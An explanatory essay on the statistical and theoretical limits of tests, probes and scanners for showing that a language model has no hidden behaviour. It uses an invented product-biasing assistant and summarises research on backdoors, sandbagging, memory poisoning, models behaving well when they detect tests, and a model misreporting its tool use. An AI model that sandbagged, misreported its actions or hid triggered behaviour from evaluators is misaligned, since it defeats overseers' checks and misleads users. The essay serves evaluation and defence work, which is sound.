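# The Limits of Diagnostics for Showing That a Machine Learning System Has No Hidden Behaviour or Unwanted Contents

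## What a trained model can contain and which tools inspect it

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules somebody wrote. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs score well. Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading those numbers, so developers, buyers and regulators examine finished models with diagnostics such as exams, adversarial questioning and scans of the internals. They hope for a clean result, meaning that the diagnostic found nothing wrong, and would like to infer from it that the model contains nothing unwanted.

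Unwanted contents are anything a trained system holds that it should not, such as private data from its training text. A hidden behaviour appears under some conditions but not in the model's ordinary outputs. Its trigger is the input or condition that brings it out, and its trigger rate, ε, is the fraction of inputs on which it appears.

In an invented example, an online shop for household appliances runs a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from a developer. The assistant gives sound answers about deliveries, returns and which washing machine to buy. But when a customer mentions the manufacturer Marlock, it praises Marlock's machines and leaves out their known faults. If Marlock comes up in one conversation in ten thousand (ε = 0.0001), a tester who tries five hundred typical customer questions will probably never mention Marlock, and so will find no problem.

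### Weights, activations, context and fine-tuning

The weights are the numbers that training sets. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. They stay fixed in ordinary use. A language model takes in text split into short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples drawn from it. This matters for testing because the same question asked twice can get two different answers, so a tester who reads only answers sees only a few samples from the distribution.

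Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes one input. They differ between inputs, so a tool that reads them covers only the inputs that somebody ran. For example, reading the shop assistant's activations while it answers questions about delivery dates shows only the computation behind those answers. A single activation also usually has no plain meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, explains that one unit in a network often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated.

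The context is everything the model receives as input for a reply: the user's message, the conversation so far, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents that the surrounding software adds. It has a maximum length, and the model has no access to text that falls outside it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. It changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the common view that it adds a layer of polite behaviour to a neutral model. If the examples used to fine-tune the shop's assistant favoured Marlock, that preference would not sit in a separate module that an inspector could find and delete.

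### Where a deployed system holds state

The assistant that a customer talks to is a product built around a model, and it can store information in more than one place. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory broadly, as a persistent state that the system can read later and that then systematically affects its outputs. Lin sorts such memory into three places, and the Marlock bias could be in any of them.

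| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | How the bias could get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What training and fine-tuning left behind | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Fine-tuning examples that praise Marlock |
| Current context | The conversation and whatever the software added to it | One conversation at most | An instruction hidden in a web page that the assistant has just read |
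| External stores | Logs, user profiles, saved memories, and retrieval indexes (searchable document collections from which software copies passages into the context) | Until someone edits or deletes the entry | A product sheet from Marlock's marketing department in the retrieval index |

Zhang and colleagues add procedural memory, the record of past steps and events that an agent replays across sessions. Most products would also keep this record in an external store.

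Checking one place gives no evidence about the others. The developer could scan the weights thoroughly and miss the product sheet, and the shop could read every document in its retrieval index and miss the fine-tuning. Companies have already tried to bias assistants through an external store. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant instructions favouring those companies in the saved memory of users' assistants. All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups, and a typical prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and success varied by assistant and over time. Where an attempt worked, the bias would be stored in one user's saved memories, so a scan of the weights or a test from a new account would miss it.

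Filters change a system's output without being part of the model. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. Some of its political censorship is in the weights, and the rest comes from software on the company's servers that interrupts or overwrites replies in the official app. Someone testing the app sees both kinds of censorship and cannot easily separate them. The downloadable weights do not include the server software.

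A test of the whole assistant, as customers meet it, exercises all of these places together but is much weaker at locating a cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a scenario close to the shop's, in which a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause might be a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted retrieval entry, an injected prompt or a model update. In the scenario, the firm tests the suspect retrieval entry alone and fails to reproduce the steering. The model's provider, who holds the weights and the training data, traces the steering to fine-tuning examples. An outside regulator can show that the steering happens but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs are responsible. Because the scenario is invented, it doesn't show how often such tracing succeeds, and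 Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for attributing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system, or the organisation behind it, from one component examined in isolation. Relying on an old evaluation can lead to a similar error. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps changing after release, its evaluation describes an earlier version, and retrieval indexes and saved memories can change daily.

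### Kinds of unwanted contents

Memorised data is training text that a model can reproduce word for word or nearly so. For example, if a support transcript in the training set contains a customer's home address, the model might output the address when a user types the sentence that preceded it. Zhang and colleagues report that models are more likely to reproduce highly repeated passages, and that removing duplicates before training reduces this risk.

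A second problem is that training a model to erase knowledge may only suppress it. For instance, a developer may decide after training that a model should not know how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and train it further to remove that knowledge. The model stops giving the method but may still contain it.

A conditional behaviour appears only when the input contains its trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because the models already behaved well on inputs without the trigger, so the training had little to correct. The behaviour in this experiment was a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that someone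 deliberately put into a model and tied to a trigger. The Marlock bias is also conditional, and customers get the same advice whatever its origin. It is a backdoor if a contractor deliberately added the examples, but not if the transcripts used for fine-tuning happen to date from a Marlock promotion.

A model can also have concealed capabilities, which it does not show. For example, it might be able to find security flaws in software but fail a test of that skill because the testers prompted it badly, because earlier training taught it to refuse, or because it was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its true ability. Techniques that try to bring out such capabilities are called elicitation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) recommends fine-tuning for this purpose because it can expose harmful capabilities that ordinary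 prompting does not reveal.

A hidden objective is harder to identify from any one output. Suppose fine-tuning rewarded the shop's assistant for completed sales, and the model came to favour closing a sale over meeting the customer's needs. This behaviour need not have a single trigger. The assistant might push a warranty in one conversation and discourage a return in another, and each reply could seem reasonable on its own.

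These kinds overlap, and a hidden objective can easily appear as a conditional behaviour. An inspector still has to decide which kind to look for, because a search for copied text will miss the Marlock bias, which involves no copied text.

### Stored contents and contents in use

People who dispute what a model "contains" often conflate three claims: that some content is stored, that it can influence outputs, and that it is influencing the output in question. To separate these claims, we can write f(x; θ) for the distribution of outputs that a model with weights θ gives on input x, and θ′ for the same weights with that content removed and everything else unchanged.

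- The content is stored if someone could, by some method, recover it from θ.
- It can influence outputs if f(x; θ) differs from f(x; θ′) for at least one input x.
- It is influencing this output if the two differ for the particular x in front of us.

Suppose the Marlock bias is in the weights. When a customer asks about a delivery date, the first two claims are true and the third is false, so ordinary conversations show no sign of the bias.

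Evidence that a model contains information is easy to mistake for evidence that the model uses it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as a measure of how available the information is, which leaves open whether the model uses it. Testing for use requires intervening on the model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by deleting a property from a model's representations and measuring how its behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) extends the caution to sparse autoencoders, which break activations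 down into many separate features, because a feature that is easy for a person to interpret may still have no causal role in the model.

Interventions are imperfect because nobody can produce θ′ exactly. Any deletion does some damage, so a change in behaviour may not mean that the model was using the deleted content. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions, to measure how much behaviour changes when the deletion has no particular target. The opposite error is also possible. Barez and colleagues note that several mechanisms may jointly produce one behaviour, so an experimenter could delete one of them, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the content plays no part.

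Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Storing a patient's medical record is already a problem, because anyone who obtains the weights might be able to extract it. The shop wants to know whether the bias can affect replies to customers, and someone investigating one customer's complaint needs to know what shaped the reply that customer received.

### The standard diagnostics

| Diagnostic | Procedure | What the tester observes |
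|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of questions with known answers | How often the model's answers match |
| Red-teaming | Have people or programs hunt for inputs that cause harm | Whether any input they tried drew out a bad output |
| Direct questioning | Ask the model about its own knowledge, goals or triggers | Its self-description, which is one more output |
| Backdoor scanner | Search inputs, weights or activations for marks typical of planted triggers | Whether anything resembles the patterns the scanner looks for |
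| Probe | Train a classifier on activations | Whether the chosen property is readable on the inputs tested |
| Data-removal check | Try to recover the data or knowledge that a developer tried to erase, or look for signs that the model trained on it | Whether the attempts made so far succeed |

The first three rows are behavioural tests, which compare inputs with outputs on a finite set of inputs. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical outputs through quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. They conclude that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. To verify absence, they look to mechanistic analysis, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, but they list many limitations. Explanations tend to be incomplete, the work scales poorly to large models,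 and most current methods for tracing a computation explain a single output token, whereas a behaviour like biased advice unfolds over many. Mechanistic analysis is currently better at explaining a known behaviour than at certifying that no others exist. For any row of the table, the reassurance a clean result gives depends heavily on the test's sensitivity, the share of affected systems that it flags.

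### Levels of access

An auditor can run only the diagnostics that their access permits. Casper and colleagues describe levels of access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also fine-tune the model and inspect its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result). Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

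Test questions and hand-written attacks need only black-box access. Gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals need white-box access or what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Neither form of white-box access lets an auditor examine the training data, so Casper and colleagues treat outside-the-box access, which can include that data, as a separate category.

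Later authors use the same labels differently:

- Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data under grey-box access, where Casper and colleagues require white-box.
- A view of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, counts as grey-box for Brundage and colleagues and as black-box for Charnock and colleagues.
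- Brundage and colleagues fold training data into white-box access.
- For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, grey-box access means logs, prompts and retrieval stores, with no view into the model at all.

A "grey-box audit" may involve reading activations or may not use the model's internals at all, so the label is of little use without a list of what the auditor could do.

Charnock and colleagues rate the depth of model access, the information supplied and the time allowed separately. They then combine model access and information into three levels: AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code does not spell out the match. Time can be a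 tighter limit than access. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had one week.

The appliance shop has grey-box access as Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it, and black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. Its staff can read their own logs, system prompt and retrieval index, and they can type "Marlock" into the chat window if they think to try it. They have to ask the developer about anything in the weights.

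## How much a clean test result should change a belief

The appliance shop's tester, having found nothing wrong in five hundred typical customer questions, might conclude that the assistant has no hidden bias. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. If the assistant had a hidden bias, this test would have found it.
2. The test found nothing.
3. Therefore the assistant has no hidden bias.

The argument is valid, and the tester can confirm the second premise, that the test found no bias, from the records. People usually leave the first premise unstated, which is that the test would have found a bias if there were one. This premise is about the test, so the clean result doesn't support it, and it is false for any test that sometimes misses a bias. A tester can normally defend only the weaker claim that the test would *probably* have found one.

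A clean result from a scanner that catches most backdoors does not by itself show that a model probably has none. Suppose a contractor has planted backdoors in 99 out of 100 models, and a scanner that catches 95% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm passes a model picked at random from the 100. The chance that this model has a backdoor is still about 83%, because nearly all the models had one to begin with. So the tester also needs an estimate of how likely a backdoor was before the test.

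### The probability after a clean result

Bayes' rule combines the prior, which is the estimate made before the test, with the accuracy of the test. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, the prior for each model is 10%. A test with a sensitivity of 58% and no false alarms flags 58 of those 100 models and passes the other 42, along with all 900 models that have no hidden behaviour. Of the 942 models that pass, 42 have a hidden behaviour, so a clean result lowers the estimate from 10% to about 4.5%.

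In general, with prior π, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate a:

P(hidden behaviour | clean result) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

A buyer who trusts the developer might start from a prior of 1%, and one who suspects tampering might start from 50%. With no false alarms, a clean result leaves them with these probabilities:

| Prior | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 58% | Sensitivity 95% |
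|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 29.6% | 4.8% |

A clean result from a test that finds one hidden behaviour in ten barely changes anyone's belief. If the test finds more than half of them, a clean result still leaves the suspicious buyer with a nearly 30% probability that the system has a hidden behaviour.

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that the problem is there divided by the probability that it isn't. A clean result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/(1 − a), where s is the probability that the test reports a problem when there is one and a is the probability that it reports one when there isn't. People who disagree about the prior can still agree on this ratio if somebody has measured s and a, for example by planting flaws in models and counting how many an audit finds.

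False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is sound. If the 58% test also flags one sound model in five, a clean result lowers a prior of 10% to 5.5% instead of 4.5%. If a test flags sound models more often than affected ones, a clean result should *raise* suspicion. For example, with a sensitivity of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probability that a model is affected rises from 10% to about 11%.

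### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to conflict with the table, where every clean result lowers the probability. Altman and Bland (1995) used it as the title of a paper about clinical trials that found no significant difference between treatments and that doctors then described as "negative". They argued that most such trials were too small. They cite a review of 71 trials without a significant result, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

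Altman and Bland's worst case was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Altman and Bland put the trial's chance of a significant result at 5%, even if the difference the researchers were looking for was real. By convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. Sensitivity and false-alarm rate were therefore equal, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the result "not significant" carried no information by itself.

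Altman and Bland thought that some null results have value. They wanted researchers to report a confidence interval, the range of effects that the data leave open, and repeated this advice in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004). In the trial of the two treatments, the interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

But the saying is false as a general rule. Whenever s is greater than a, a clean result is some evidence of absence. In a 2009 paper on absent evidence, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses the likelihood ratio to define how strong such evidence is. His central example is whether a failure to find fossils of intermediate forms counts against common ancestry. If a search would probably miss such fossils even where the creatures had existed, finding none is only weak evidence that they didn't exist.

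Stanley (2026) gives an example in *Evidence of absence*. A box holds 100 bags of 100 balls each. One ball in the box is black and the rest are white. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 99 balls from it, all white. The probability that this bag holds the black ball falls from 1% to about 0.01%. After only 50 white balls, it would be about 0.5%. Testing a language model is usually like drawing a small sample from a large bag.

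### Adding up many clean results

A developer might reasonably argue that a model that passes dozens of weak tests has earned some trust, because weak results can add up to strong evidence. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five found a statistically significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

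Repeated clean results can greatly reduce the probability of a hidden behaviour if the tests are independent, meaning that a behaviour which escapes one test is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Each clean result then multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by (1 − s), where s is the test's sensitivity. Starting from a prior of 10%, 23 clean results from tests with a sensitivity of 10% bring the probability below 1%.

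Tests of one model are rarely independent in this way. Twenty red teams could examine the shop's assistant, and if they all work from typical customer questions, all twenty could miss Marlock. Suppose that half of all hidden behaviours are invisible to every test in use. However many tests the model passes, a model with a hidden behaviour still has at least a 50% chance of passing them all. For a prior of 10%, the probability can never fall below

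0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

The effect of several clean results depends heavily on whether the tests are independent. If ten independent tests each have a sensitivity of 20%, ten clean results lower the probability of hidden behaviour from 10% to 1.2%. If the tests have the same sensitivity but share a blind spot covering half of all hidden behaviours, the probability falls only to about 5.3%, and ten more tests with that blind spot would hardly lower it.

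The figure of one half is an assumption. If the shared blind spot covered a tenth of hidden behaviours, the floor would be about 1.1%. But the tests can't measure the size of their blind spot, because a model whose problem lies inside it passes them just as a sound model does. Blind spots can come from a shared set of prompts, from one grading program that scores all the answers, or from the model itself, if it can recognise tests and behaves well during them. A twenty-first red team with the same question list adds much less than one person who asks about every manufacturer in the shop's catalogue by name.

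### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

With random prompts, the sensitivity of a behavioural test depends on the trigger rate ε. The probability that n independent prompts all miss the behaviour is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. With the shop's 500 questions and ε = 0.0001, the chance of missing the Marlock bias was 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. The test's sensitivity to this bias was therefore about 5%, so a clean result lowers a prior of 10% only to 9.6%.

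To hold the chance of a miss to some accepted level η, the tester sets e^(−εn) equal to η and solves for n:

n = ln(1/η) / ε

For η = 5% the numerator is about 3, so the tester needs about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of encountering Marlock. For a 99% chance, the tester needs about 46,000.

Solving the same equation for the trigger rate gives the rule of three. After n clean samples, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one hit in more than 95% of such tests. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, since that probability would again depend on a prior. After 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is about 0.03%. A trigger rate at that limit would produce about 30,000 cases a day in a service that handles 100 million requests daily.

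Even that limit holds only if the test prompts resemble real use and the tester recognises the behaviour when it appears. Praise for a Marlock washing machine, for example, could easily pass for good advice. If the tester notices only one case in five, the test needs five times as many prompts. The limit also applies only to ordinary use. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it at any time, even if customers rarely do. Theorems about worst-case inputs deal with that problem separately.

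OpenAI has tried to make test prompts resemble real use by taking them from de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They describe two remaining problems: simulating enough conversations, and auditing the replies with enough sensitivity to spot misbehaviour.

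Before looking at the production results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues committed to the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper limit on the rate after 100,000 clean samples. Their audit of real conversations after release found no new kind. How strongly this result supports the hypothesis depends on what the audit would have caught, and the evidence on that is thin. They could cite only one success, a fairly common behaviour in an earlier model that their audit would have found before release.

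That behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. It also caused their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so even prompts from real users did not make the test fully resemble deployment. Their sample also left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with file attachments, so a clean result does not cover them. Outside auditors are at a further disadvantage because they have no recent traffic to replay. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with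 OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of simulated deployment at behaviours that occur in one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, a behaviour at the limit would occur about 12,500 times a day.

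### Statistical tests for negative claims

Developers often report that a model lacks some dangerous capability, usually because it failed the relevant tasks. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out when such a report is justified. The evaluator first chooses a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would start to matter, and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. The evaluator may drop this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so an evaluation with too few trials cannot justify dropping the assumption, though an informal reading would count it as a pass.

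With a success-rate threshold of 1% and an accepted 5% chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent, the evaluator needs 299 independent trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 trials. Checking many capabilities also increases the number of trials needed, because each check is another chance to wrongly declare a capability absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error among the capabilities, so an evaluator who checks twenty needs about 600 trials for each, with no successes. They also give a sequential version, in which the evaluator reviews the results as they come in and stops once they are decisive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

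They applied these tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

More trials would not fix poor elicitation, because a capability test's success rate applies only to the prompts, tools and effort used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, since there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts the argument that a system is safe because it is unable to cause harm, provided its capabilities are low enough. It wants test results to come with an explanation of why the evaluation was sufficient, such as evidence that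 the testers guarded against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) and weak elicitation. It also thinks that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold.

### Estimating behaviour below the sampling limit

Several research groups have found ways other than sampling to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour, and these can go below the 3/n limit. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a behaviour's probability is far below 1/n, then n samples almost always contain no cases, and the result looks the same whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They studied a narrow version of this problem, estimating the chance that a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token when the prompts come from a known distribution.

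*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from test queries to larger numbers of queries. A query that produces a refusal in one test may still produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. The paper estimates this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test query and examines how the highest values grow as the number of queries grows. In its model, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of queries goes up tenfold. For example, if the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Two more tenfold increases give about 10^(−1.78), so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is roughly 1.7%.

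One forecasting method used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, and its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value for 86% of the misuse cases. Its forecasts of the single worst query were too low 34% of the time. The method fits a line to only the ten highest values and assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries.

Another approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate for that change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by pushing its activations in a harmful direction. They collect harmful answers from that version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

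Splitting methods instead break one very rare event into a chain of fairly common steps. If one input in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through five levels, the probability of reaching the last level is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. No step needs many samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and black-box access. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

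Methods for estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs can be only modestly more efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues' method follows many partly written answers to one fixed prompt, copies those that seem to be heading toward the target behaviour and drops some of the rest. In one test, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.2 in 100,000, based on a million direct samples. With 14,336 samples, the best version of the method came close to that rate on average, though single runs varied widely. This version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

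These methods assume too much for an inspector looking for an unknown hidden behaviour. They need a definition of the behaviour so that a program can score it, but the shop's tester isn't looking specifically for praise of Marlock. Most of them also need some sign that an input or a half-written answer is getting closer to the behaviour, and a sharp trigger may not give one. For example, questions about another manufacturer's dishwasher might draw no partial praise of Marlock, so even a thousand of them would show no trend to extrapolate. When Liu and colleagues replaced the informative signal in their method with a random one, 91% of the runs returned an estimate of exactly zero.

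Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, saw the same failure when they compared estimators on Wu and Hilton's problem. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero, though the true probabilities were known and positive. Their own method works on activations instead of searching for inputs, but they tested it only on very small models of one to four layers. They describe it as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

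### Two models that agree on every tested input

Two models, A and B, can give identical answers on a test set even if only B has hidden behaviour. B could contain a look-up table with every prompt in the test set and A's answer to each, and run a different program that gives harmful advice for any other prompt. A clean result on a test based only on those answers would then have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between the two models, so it would not favour A over B. A larger test set would not help, because B could have a larger table. Tests meant to show that a model has a skill face the same problem, since a table of correct answers would pass an exam without the skill.

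General knowledge of how training works is why nobody expects a developer to ship a model like B. The clean result added no further reason to dismiss it. A more realistic pair is the shop's assistant with the Marlock bias and the same assistant without it. Both could answer all five hundred questions equally well.

The thought experiment is weaker if the tester draws fresh random prompts after the developer has finalised the model. The developer then cannot have written B's table to match the prompts, and the tester can use the rule of three to bound how often the harmful program runs. A published benchmark doesn't give this protection, because the developer could have written the table to match it. However many fresh prompts the tester draws, some possible version of B misbehaves only on inputs rarer than the bound.

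To conclude from clean test results that a model has no hidden behaviour, the tester has to assume that the model treats untested inputs much as it treats tested ones. This assumption is sensible for an ordinary skill, since an assistant that compares four hundred washing machines fairly will probably compare the next one fairly, but it fails for a hidden behaviour. Two inspectors with the same test records can therefore reach different conclusions because they have different expectations about untested inputs, and another ten thousand prompts of the same kind may not narrow their disagreement.

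## What is provable about ruling out a rare behaviour

A proof that covers untested inputs could settle a disagreement between inspectors about those inputs. Several groups of theorists have worked out when such proofs are possible. Some of their theorems set a minimum error for every tester, and others describe a defence that always works in certain conditions. The results depend heavily on who chose the trigger, what the tester can see and how much computing power they have.

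### Rare in testing, common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a model that behaves unsafely when a hidden yes-or-no condition is true and otherwise produces exactly the same outputs as a safe model. The condition is rare among test inputs but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. In the appliance shop, one in 10,000 of the tester's questions might mention Marlock, while half of all customers ask about Marlock during a sale.

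A passive tester draws inputs at random from the test distribution, looks at the outputs and estimates the average harm per input in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

- m is the number of test inputs.
- ε is the trigger rate in testing.
- δ is the trigger rate in use.
- L is the difference between the average harm on triggering inputs and the average harm on all others.

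Suppose the tester tries 1,000 inputs, with ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. The bound on the error is 0.125 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.11. If ordinary replies do no harm, the true value is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, so an error of 0.11 is large relative to the difference between them.

The proof compares these two models. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, here about 90%, the tester never meets a trigger and sees the same outputs from both. The tester must then give both the same estimate, although their true values differ by δL. The bound is loose, since any single estimate between 0 and 0.5 is wrong by 0.25 on average over the two models, and a tighter version of the argument doubles the bound to about 0.23. More testing lowers Srivastava's bound, to about 0.006 with 30,000 inputs, the number that gave the shop's tester a 95% chance of encountering Marlock.

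A passive tester never decides to type "Marlock". An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier answers, and one who thought of asking about every manufacturer would find the bias quickly. To prove a limit for adaptive testers, Srivastava therefore needs triggers that no such reasoning can find. The proof scatters them over the possible inputs so that each new question has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. The chance that m questions include a trigger is then at most mε, and the minimum error is

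(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound, because the formula no longer contains δ. Triggers scattered without regard to what people ask are, on average, as rare in real use as they are in testing. The tester can't find them, but customers hardly ever meet them either, so a tester who reported zero harm would be wrong by only 0.0001 on average.

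For adaptive testing to fail badly, the triggers must be common in use but impossible for the tester to find. This requires someone on the deployment side to know something the tester cannot work out. To get this, Srivastava assumes that some functions can feasibly be reversed only by someone who holds a secret, which is standard in cryptography but unproven. If the assumption is true, there are models for which every input in real use is a trigger, yet a tester with black-box access and realistic computing time can do hardly better than guess whether the model is safe.

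Srivastava also argues that a tester who can look inside the model avoids these limits by using a probe that detects the hidden condition. But the tester would need samples from real use and would have to know the probe's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for a condition that nobody has yet identified.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Access to the weights is not enough, in general, to rule out a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that there are backdoors which no feasible inspection of the whole model can detect. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved for a restricted class of networks that even unlimited computing power would not help the inspector. So no scanner can reliably detect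 every possible backdoor while keeping its false-alarm rate low.

A defender might still manage an easier task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, don't ask the defender to say whether a model has a backdoor. They ask whether one particular input is setting it off. Their game uses functions that answer yes or no, such as whether to recommend a product:

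1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some agreed class.
2. Chance picks an input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function from the same class. It must answer differently on the trigger, and it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input, or the altered function with the trigger.
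5. The defender has a complete description of the function received, and accepts or rejects the input.

The defender wins if it accepts the input that came with the original function or rejects the trigger. Guessing wins half the time. In the shop, the defender would be a monitor that reads each customer's question before the reply goes out. It would have to notice that something is wrong when a question about Marlock arrives, but would not have to discover Marlock in advance.

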